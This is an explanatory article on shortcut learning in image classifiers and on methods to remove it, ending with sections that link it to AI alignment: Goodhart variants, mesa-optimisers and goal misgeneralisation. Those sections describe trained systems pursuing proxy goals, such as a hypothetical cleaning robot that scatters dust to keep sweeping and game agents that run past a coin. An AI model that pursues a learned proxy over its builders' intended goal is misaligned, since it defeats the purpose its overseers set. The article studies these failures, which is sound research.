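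Whether longer training helps depends on whether the data contains examples that conflict with the cue, and on whether the network learns from those examples or memorises them. The worked example improves with time, though very slowly. The crescents did not improve at all, because a straight line classified every point correctly and the data contained nothing to correct it. The accounts are compatible on this point, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the failure, even in the simplest tasks.

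None of these experiments has yet shown how much each mechanism contributes in an ordinary collection of photographs. Most use cues that a researcher added, with known size and reliability. Even the Waterbirds pictures are composites. The celebrity portraits come closer to a natural case because nobody pasted a cue into them. But Tsoy and Konstantinov set the correlation between hair colour and gender by choosing which portraits to include.

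## Attempts to remove the reliance, and what they revealed

Since 2019, researchers have published many training methods meant to stop a network from relying on a cue. These methods also test what the network had learned. Retraining just the last layer, for instance, can work only if the earlier layers already compute something close to the core feature.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues built invariant risk minimisation on their suggestion that a cue's link with the label varies between data sources. The method treats each source as a separate "environment" and looks for a representation, a set of numbers computed from the image, for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. A representation based on pasture fails this condition if pasture is a stronger sign of a cow in one country than in another, while one based on the animal should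 meet it.

Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the network's output and λ is the weight of the penalty. The multiplier w stays at 1 throughout. The derivative measures whether making every output slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the network is too cautious or too confident there, and the penalty rises.

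They tested the method on the coloured digits that the gradient starvation researchers later used. Some labels are randomly flipped, which limits a rule based on the digit to 75% accuracy. The two environments were the two parts of the training data, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. In the test data, colour is usually paired with the wrong label.

A short calculation shows how the penalty separates digit from colour. If a rule gives its answer a probability of q and is right with frequency p, the derivative is c(q − p), where c = ln(q/(1 − q)). The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a digit rule with q = 0.75 has no penalty. For a colour rule, q = 0.85 is slightly too high in one environment and slightly too low in the other, and the two penalties add up to about 0.015. But the colour rule's total loss over both environments is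 about 0.85, compared with 1.12 for the digit rule. If these were the only two options, λ would have to be about 20 before training favoured the digit.

| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant training lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50. It relied on keeping the two environments separate, since the pooled data favour colour, and it worked without anyone identifying colour as the cue. The same network output still meant something slightly different in each environment, mostly when the network was most confident.

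Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the method finds the invariant rule for linear models, given enough sufficiently different environments, but they could not prove an equivalent result for nonlinear models such as deep networks.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines the gap between the principle and the penalty used to approximate it. In its experiments, the penalty's failures are more evident on versions of the coloured digits in which colour, rather than the digit, has the stable link with the label. Success on the original task may therefore depend partly on details of that task, not only on the method's ability to detect what stays constant.

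An earlier benchmark result was even worse. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another set of coloured digits, in which each label had two colours. One version had four environments, each with a fixed colour for each label. The other had two environments, which mixed each label's colours 60:40 and 40:60. Invariant training did no better than ordinary training in either version, although a network trained on grey digits worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colours in common, as the description suggests, colour identified the label in every environment. A rule based on colour would then have been as invariant as one based on the digit, and the penalty could not have distinguished between them.

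### Waterbirds and the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues took a more direct approach, in which someone names the cue in advance. They built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (oceans and lakes) or land backgrounds (two kinds of forest). Seabirds and waterfowl counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the birds in each class were on the matching background.

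| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group. Like the rule that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on, a rule that used only the background would score 95% overall and 0% on the worst group.

Instead of the average loss over all the pictures, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

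minimise over θ: max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ for the loss on a picture and E_g for the average over group g. The algorithm also gives each group a weight that grows exponentially when the group's loss is high, so its pictures have more influence on the next update. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual, but every training picture needs a label for its background as well as its bird.

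Arjovsky and colleagues had considered training for the worst environment but rejected it because it amounts to reweighting the environments. Under any weighting of their two environments, colour still predicts the label at least 80% of the time. Groups avoid this problem because they separate pictures in which the cue agrees with the label from pictures in which it does not. In an equal mixture of the four Waterbirds groups, for example, the background does not predict the label.

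With the usual settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. On the celebrity portraits, where gender is the cue for hair colour, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1%. The networks had fitted nearly every training picture in every group, so the loss was close to zero everywhere. With no group doing worse than the others, group DRO's objective was no different from the standard one.

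Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. In one experiment they made the standard penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong, and in another they stopped training after one epoch. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| | Ordinary, training pictures | Ordinary, test pictures | Group DRO, training pictures | Group DRO, test pictures |
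|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

With ordinary training under the strong penalty, the network got only 35.7% of its worst training group right, so its perfect score under the usual settings probably depended on memorising many of the exceptions. Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions, whereas under group DRO it had to find a rule that covered them.

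Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C at 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Some drop in average accuracy is expected because the background predicts the correct label in 95% of the pictures.

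Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group after a wider search of settings, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Showing the network all four groups equally often gave 88.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from knowing the groups rather than from the new objective.

Approximate groups can also help. For the portraits, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by whether the person wore lipstick instead of by gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. They also warn that their results benefited from the validation set they used to choose settings, in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. Builders who set aside a random part of their own data for validation would have very few conflicting examples to tune on.

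### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO retrains the whole network, as if the original had learned the wrong features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether it had in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features the earlier layers produce. A network that relies on the background might lack good features for the bird, or it might have them but give them too little weight.

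Researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested the networks on pictures with backgrounds and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey.

| Match between bird and background in training | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
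| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any conflicting examples and misclassified most of the worst group. It still classified birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data, so it had learned the bird's features, but the background outweighed them in the worst group.

A weakness of this experiment is that the networks had already learned from ImageNet, where birds are common. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures that combined a cue with a core feature. The cue, in the top half, was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the core feature, in the bottom half, was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the cue always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every example in at least one group where the two conflicted. But a logistic regression trained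 on their final features with balanced data could still identify the other digit or the clothing with high accuracy. For cars and trucks, it came close to the best possible accuracy only if at least 1% of the networks' training pictures were conflicting examples.

In a similar test, Shah and colleagues found that networks use only the simple feature. This still holds for the networks' answers, but the networks' internal features can contain much more, except perhaps when the core feature is much harder to learn and no training picture conflicts with the cue.

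Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept an ordinarily trained network but replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small set of pictures in which all groups were equally common. They fitted the layer ten times on different balanced samples, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and averaged the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the portraits, which is about as good as group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset. Fitting the new layer on pictures held out from the original training worked significantly better than fitting it on training pictures, presumably because the network's features are misleadingly good for pictures it has memorised.

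Reliance on texture was harder to correct. Fitting a new last layer on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings raised the share of shape answers from 21.4% to only 34.0%. Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training the whole network on such pictures. The ordinary network's features therefore held some information about shape, but full training must have produced features that it lacked.

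In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, too, training the last layer on clean data did not undo all the damage. Skewed data raised their ResNet-18's error on clean Waterbirds pictures from 2.1% to 18.2%, and a last layer trained on clean data lowered it to about 7.4%, still more than three times the original. For VGG-11, an older convolutional network, skewed data raised the error on the photographs with a digit in the corner from 7.2% to 52.4%, and a clean last layer lowered it to about 18%. Tsoy and Konstantinov call the remaining damage "core feature forgetting", because the earlier layers no longer provide everything that the clean network used.

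The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The cue matched the label more often in these experiments than in standard Waterbirds, and Tsoy and Konstantinov compare each repaired network with one trained without the skew, while Kirichenko and colleagues mostly compare theirs with other repairs. A repaired network can reach 93% worst-group accuracy and still have lost some of the core feature. Together, the studies indicate that ordinary training usually keeps most of the core feature but underweights it, and that more of the feature is lost when the cue predicts the label almost perfectly or the concept is hard to learn. The word "sufficient" in Kirichenko and colleagues' title is therefore too strong as a general claim.

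### Removing one cue and strengthening another

Waterbirds has one planted cue, whereas real datasets contain many cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens to the other cues when a method suppresses one. It began with a watermark that nobody had planted as a cue. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all classes.

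Li and colleagues then laid a transparent watermark of the Chinese word for "shortcut" over every validation picture, so the text differed from that in the training data. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across 19 combinations of network and training method, carton accuracy rose by an average of about 27 points. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures and not on ImageNet itself, gained 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in the very large web collections used to train some versions of CLIP.

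The rise for cartons is good evidence of reliance on the watermark, because added text should not otherwise make a carton easier to recognise. The overall fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by 27 points, but the average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by less than 8 points, so the overlay probably also lowered accuracy by covering part of the object.

UrbanCars is a dataset built to control two cues at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears against an urban or country background, beside another object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the pictures. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost, compared with their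 accuracy on the training mixture, when one or both cues did not match the car.

| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| New last layer, background labelled | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
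| New last layer, object labelled | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When group DRO used labels for the background, reliance on the background fell, but reliance on the object more than doubled. This happened because the objective's four groups combine the type of car with the type of background, and the object still matches the car 95% of the time in each group. A network that used the object would therefore do well in every group. However, all of the repairs reduced the loss when both cues were wrong.

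Methods that guess the groups had the same problem. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, treats its mistakes as likely conflicting examples and gives them more weight in a second training. After one epoch, the first network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one epoch made the final network rely less on the background and more on the object, while stopping after two had the opposite effect. A network's early mistakes hint at a cue it has learned by then, but a different cue may dominate an epoch later.

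Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, though the evidence is weaker. They fitted a new last layer using repainted pictures, which reduces reliance on texture. This increased the model's reliance on a watermark to recognize cartons: the accuracy gained from the watermark rose from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 cartons, so the increase amounts to three pictures.

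The last layer ensemble method trains a separate last layer for each known kind of cue, using pictures in which that cue has been altered. A small classifier predicts which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the losses in accuracy fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method does not need the cues in each picture to be labeled, but someone has to know what the cues are and how to alter them.

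### When the data never separate cue and concept

All these repairs depend on information beyond ordinary labelled pictures, because such pictures alone can't distinguish the intended concept from a cue that always accompanies it. Suppose every landbird in a collection is on land and every waterbird is on water. If one team wants to classify birds and another wants to classify habitats, they have the same pictures and the same labels under different names. Any training method that uses only pictures and labels will therefore produce the same network for both teams, apart from random variation. That network must be wrong for one of the teams when it classifies a picture of a waterbird in a forest.

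If every waterbird in the training set appears on water and every landbird on land, neither more images of the same kind nor a better optimiser would stop a network from relying on the background. Invariant risk minimisation cannot penalise that reliance, because the background predicts the label as reliably as the bird does in every environment. Group DRO cannot correct it either, because the two groups in which bird and background conflict are empty. Last-layer retraining can still work, as it did for the Waterbirds network trained without conflicting examples, but only because the balanced set used for retraining contains such examples.

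Li and colleagues describe removing shortcuts without any inductive bias as "theoretically impossible". An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others, such as rules based on objects in the centre of a picture. A bias that can lead to the right rule for the bird team would lead to the wrong one for the habitat team. Ordinary gradient descent also has an inductive bias, but it depends on how simple or available a feature is, which has no necessary connection with what the builders want.

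Conflicting examples do not always show which feature is intended. In the coloured digits, colour and digit disagree in many training pictures, and the labels match the colour more often than the digit. Identifying the digit as the intended feature requires the further assumption that the intended feature is the one whose reliability stays the same. This assumption held because Arjovsky and colleagues designed the test that way.

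### Learning several rules and asking which is right

When several rules fit the training data, a network can learn more than one, and a person can then choose between them. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, which trains several predictors to agree on the training data and disagree on a second set of pictures. If the training pictures show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the second set mixes these pairings, one predictor could use the background and another the bird. The second set needs no labels, but its pictures must break the link between the cue and the concept.

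Choosing a second set that is easy to tell apart from the training data can also create a new problem. If its pictures are blurrier, for instance, a predictor can satisfy the training objective by answering differently whenever a picture is blurry, without learning a second useful rule. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges this limitation and adds that a complex feature is better than a simple one only if it explains the data better.

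D-BAT produces candidate rules but does not identify the one the builders intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) adds that step. Its method, DivDis, uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting to find several rules that fit the original data, then uses labels for a few of those pictures to choose among them.

Very few labels may be enough to choose between candidate rules, because only pictures on which the rules disagree are informative. In the cow and camel example, with random backgrounds, the animal rule is right in 93% of the cases where it disagrees with the ground rule. One labelled picture of this kind would point to the wrong rule 7% of the time, and a majority of three about 1.4% of the time. Finding the candidate rules is harder. If the intended rule is not among them, we can only use the labels to pick the least bad alternative.

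Concept extrapolation, developed by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and others, applies the same idea to a program that takes actions. *CoinRun* (2023) tested it in a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" fitted the rewards equally well. An ordinary program trained on 100,000 levels learned to go to the right end.

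The test program, ACE, also trained on new levels with coins in other places, but received no rewards there. It compared the new scenes with the old ones to form two candidate rewards. Given a single bit of outside information to select the coin, ACE turned back to collect it in situations where the ordinary program stayed stuck at the end of the level. Without that bit, a cautious version of ACE maximised the average of the two candidates.

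The missing information can also come from more varied training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the program learned to collect them anywhere in the level. These training positions were only a small part of those used in the test, but they were enough for the program to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. A programmer can add such variation to a game by changing a setting, but a hospital cannot easily obtain X-rays in which every marker appears equally often with every disease.

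### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer architectures have reduced the errors without removing the reliance. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's Waterbirds experiments, ConvNeXt, the most recent of four architectures, had an error of 10.9% on clean test pictures after training on skewed data, compared with 25.3% for VGG-11. But after training on clean data, ConvNeXt's error was only 0.8% and VGG-11's was 2.5%, so the skew multiplied ConvNeXt's error by more than 13 and VGG-11's by about 10.

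*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tried to add information about the concept from a language model. The idea is that a written description contains information about what a waterbird is that the label "waterbird" lacks. In the explicit version, training pushed the similarity between the network's features for two pictures towards the similarity between written descriptions of their classes. In the implicit version, the image features passed through a fixed block from a language model before reaching the classifier. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds.

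| Training | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 77.0% | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Explicit guidance | 96.9% | 83.5% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| Implicit guidance | 96.7% | 86.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% |

Both versions improved accuracy on the conflicting examples. But accuracy improved more for waterbirds on water than for waterbirds on land, so the gap between those two groups grew slightly, from 64 points to 65 and 67. For landbirds, the gap narrowed by about four or five points. The gains for waterbirds may therefore come from better recognition in general, or from a greater readiness to answer "waterbird", rather than from less reliance on the background. Accuracy for waterbirds on land was still far below the 91–93% that group DRO and last-layer retraining reached years earlier. The baseline is also much lower than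 in those studies, so the set-ups differ and the scores should not be ranked together. The older methods also need background labels, which language guidance does not use.

In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) left the trained network's weights unchanged and altered its internal features while it classified a picture. To find the relevant regions, they compared maps of the areas that influenced three networks: the one being examined, one trained for the same task on roughly balanced data, and one trained to recognise the cue. A region probably supports the shortcut if the examined network resembles the cue network there in a way that the balanced network does not explain.

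Grouping the maps revealed several patterns of reliance, with different error rates, within each of five datasets, including Waterbirds. An average map for the whole dataset would have hidden these differences. Weakening the features in shortcut regions and strengthening those in task regions generally narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups. This repair doesn't require retraining the original network, but the two comparison networks need a known cue and training data in which that cue is roughly balanced.

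## Whether a classifier's cue is a misplaced goal

Concept extrapolation, the method that helped a game-playing program choose between a coin and the end of a level, comes from AI alignment, a field that studies how AI systems come to pursue goals their builders did not intend. Since 2017, alignment researchers have also discussed image classifiers, and some describe a wolf detector that responds to snow as having the wrong goal.

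Saying that the network "optimises for" snow could mean that training produced a network that responds to snow, that the network behaves as a snow detector would, or that the network itself searches for whatever scores highest on an internal measure of snow. The husky experiment is good evidence that training can produce a classifier that behaves much like a snow detector, but it is not evidence that the network performs such a search.

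### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each a simple model. In these models, someone they call a regulator has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts only cases where M is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the selection on M stronger.

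In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

When a metric is the sum of the goal and noise, a case with a very high metric probably has a high goal value, but it probably also has high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, cases with a metric of 4 have an average goal value of only 2. Similarly, picking the wolf detector with the highest training accuracy also selects for anything that raises training accuracy without helping on other images, such as a response to snow.

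This is probably the closest of the four to what happens in training, but it doesn't fit exactly. In the simple model, a higher metric still means a higher goal value on average, so selecting on the metric helps, though less than it appears to. In the cow and camel example, the rule with the higher training accuracy did much worse on random backgrounds. More pictures from the same source would not have changed that, because the background caused the difference, not noise.

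In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with predictions outside the range of the training data. It doesn't fit the wolf detector well, though the detector's problem sounds similar, because a husky on snow is not an extreme picture and nobody selected for more snow. The picture reaches the detector because somebody photographed a dog in winter. The variant would fit better if a program searched for the picture with the highest "wolf" score and ended up with a bare snowfield.

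The causal variant involves an intervention that raises the metric without advancing the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without improving what they have learned. If wolves and snow go together because both are common in cold places, a park manager could use a snow machine to raise the detector's wolf count without adding any wolves. Researchers intervened in a similar way when they pasted a copyright tag, which the classifier used as a cue for "horse", onto a picture of a Ferrari, but they were testing the classifier rather than trying to increase the number of horses.

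The adversarial variant requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, in which officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A smuggler who photographed a wolf on grass so that the detector would classify it as a husky would exploit the snow cue similarly.

| Variant | What breaks the link between metric and goal | Wolf detector example | Does it describe an ordinary husky on snow? |
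|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection also favours the difference between metric and goal | Training picks a rule whose score owes much to snow | Partly, through the choice of rule |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual values of the metric | A search for the highest score finds a bare snowfield | No |
| Causal | Someone intervenes on the metric or its causes | A park manager makes artificial snow | No |
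| Adversarial | Another party exploits the metric | A smuggler photographs a wolf on grass | No |

A classifier that relies on snow as a cue ordinarily fails because the data have changed, not because anyone has manipulated the snow. The only optimisation happened earlier, when training selected the rule that uses snow.

The regressional variant is the only one that partly fits, but its place in the taxonomy is also the most doubtful. An online critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that it isn't Goodhart's law. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person is rarely the best player. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone used it to pick a team, and using it that way need not make it worse. Neither Goodhart's original wording nor the popular version describes such a case.

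The critique discusses widening Goodhart's law to cover failures worse than a proxy's known imperfection would suggest. The wolf detector would then qualify more easily. If snow accompanies 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies, one might expect the detector to be wrong 5% of the time, but it could be wrong almost every time if the association reversed. This wording doesn't specify what causes the extra errors, so it would also cover failures that optimisation didn't cause.

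The same critique objects that the adversarial category is too broad. Manheim replied that the joint paper had already presented this category as less clear than the others and in need of more work. The critique also points out that the taxonomy defines some categories by statistics and another by agents, which makes it hard to show that they don't overlap or leave gaps. Its author has largely accepted this problem as unavoidable. The dispute over the adversarial category matters little here, since the husky example involves no adversary. But without the regressional variant, the taxonomy has no category for the wolf detector's ordinary mistakes.

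### Proxy alignment

Alignment researchers have also explained how a trained system could acquire a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what a system has been optimised to do and what the system itself optimises for. It calls a system an optimiser only if the system searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a way to keep water in the bottle. The paper puts image classifiers in the same category, since training optimises them for low error but they are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization".

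If training does produce a network that runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser. Training has a base objective, such as low error or high reward, and the network has a mesa-objective, which nobody specified. Assuming that the network finds the best behaviour for its own objective, they write

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

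θ stands for the network's weights, π for a way of behaving, and O_base and O_mesa for the base objective and the mesa-objective. Training performs the maximisation in the top line by changing the weights, while the network performs the one in the bottom line every time it acts. The base objective depends only on the resulting behaviour, so training cannot directly select the mesa-objective it is meant to produce.

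A mesa-optimiser is proxy-aligned if it pursues something that was correlated with the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot's own objective might be the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. This keeps the floor clean in training, but if the robot gets the chance, it scatters the dust again to keep sweeping. Another robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it starts vacuuming the soil in a potted plant.

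The snow cue resembles the first half of the sweeping example. If a classifier had the objective of calling snowy pictures "wolf", pursuing it would raise training accuracy as a side effect. But the classifier does nothing like the second half, where the robot looks for new ways to sweep more. It cannot produce more snow and does not compare ways of getting any. The classifier in the husky experiment was a weighted sum of features from a fixed network. Training adjusted those weights to maximise an objective, but the trained classifier does not choose its behaviour to maximise anything.

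Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect proxies, some of which resemble explanations for why classifiers depend on cues. Many objectives often fit the training data equally well. In their example, every door in the training mazes is red, so "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward until the program encounters a blue door. A proxy can also be simpler to represent and can save computation. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas disliking pain is much easier. These arguments are conceptual, and the paper doesn't test them on trained networks.

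A classifier compares finished scores and picks the label with the highest one. One could call this a small search, but it is very different from working out which answer would lead to some result. A more serious difficulty is that the boundary between searching and applying rules is not sharp, since any search program also follows rules step by step. Hubinger and colleagues write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The absence of a search therefore shows that a classifier isn't a mesa-optimiser, but it doesn't settle whether its cue could be called a goal in some other sense.

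### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) looked for wrong goals in programs that take actions. Reinforcement learning trains such a program by strengthening the behaviour that leads to reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the program stays competent in a new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward.

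Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, the coin-collecting game in which other researchers later tested concept extrapolation. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the program kept the skills it needed to reach the coin, still dodging enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

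Varying the coin's position in training removed most of the problem. Placing it at random in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the results, and more random placement helped further. In a similar experiment, a program had learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the program kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, so a little variety isn't always enough.

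A program that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a program that could not see the coin would reach it. Their program reached visible coins somewhat more often than that, so it may not have ignored them entirely. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper, repeated the experiment and found that the program earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so it probably collected coins only by accident.

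"Go to the end" could mean to keep moving right or to reach the wall. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The program reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. But the program's critic, the component that estimated how much reward lay ahead, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the actions had learned different proxies, so it would be misleading to attribute a single goal to the whole program.

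In another maze, the program learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 89% of 102 usable trials it went to the gem, matching colour rather than shape. This is a wrong goal only if the builders wanted lines. The training never separated colour from shape, just as an image collection in which every wolf is on snow does not separate wolves from snow.

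To define goal-directed behaviour more exactly, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely the observed path would be if the program were pursuing a reward, averaged over possible rewards, with how likely it would be if the program were following a fixed set of responses. If the first probability is higher and the program gets little reward, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for a program that kept going to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed.

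They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It is also hard to apply to a classifier, which gives one answer per picture. That answer has no effect on the next picture, so the classifier has no chance to persist or work around an obstacle. Langosco and colleagues write that capability and goal are hard to separate in ordinary supervised learning, and cite the dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features.

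### A definition based on behaviour

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, offers a definition that covers classifiers as well as programs that act. It has two parts:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a new model from scratch.
- Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it already performs the corresponding task well.

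Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, have a "desire" to pursue it, or perform a search.

Under this definition, the Waterbirds results are a better example than the wolf detector. A network that misclassified most of its worst group could still recognise the same birds on a plain grey background, and training a new last layer restored most of the lost accuracy. The network therefore already had the ability to recognise the birds, and people could bring it out quickly. Nobody seems to have run these tests on the wolf detector, so it is unclear whether its features could distinguish a wolf from a husky.

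An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* applies the idea to four image classifiers from earlier work.

| Pictures | What the builders wanted to find | What the network may have found instead |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Tumours | Rulers |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | The hospital |
| Faces | Criminals | Smiles |
| Wolves and huskies | Wolves | Snow |

The appendix lists the same capability for all four cases, "image feature detection", which is too general to meet the definition. A network that finds a ruler can detect image features, but that doesn't show that people could quickly tune it to recognise melanoma. The appendix says only that one "can interpret" these cases as goal misgeneralisation, and the evidence for doing so varies widely.

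The ruler case rests on a passing remark, which doesn't show that the network's answers followed the ruler when ruler and lesion disagreed.

The pneumonia figures are enough to test the interpretation, and they count against it. The Indiana X-rays all came from the same hospital system, so a rule that only detected the system would have an AUC little better than 0.5 on them. The network's AUC was 0.815, so it had evidently learned a good deal about pneumonia as well, and "detect the hospital" describes at most part of its behaviour.

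The faces come from a controversial 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who tried to predict criminality from photographs. Critics suggested that the people in the "non-criminal" pictures were smiling and those in the "criminal" pictures were frowning. *Goal Misgeneralization* does not endorse the research. The case fits the definition badly, because the definition requires a model that is capable of the intended task, and there is no good reason to think that any system can recognise a criminal by their face.

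The snow row has the most convincing behavioural evidence, but the researchers chose the training photographs to produce this result. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its own examples were set up in a similar way.

### What behaviour cannot settle

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak, partly because researchers could observe only what a system did. The same behaviour can come from different goals or from no goal at all. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, told an interviewer that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and that a system might just be following the wrong heuristic. She called the term "goal misgeneralisation" something of a shorthand.

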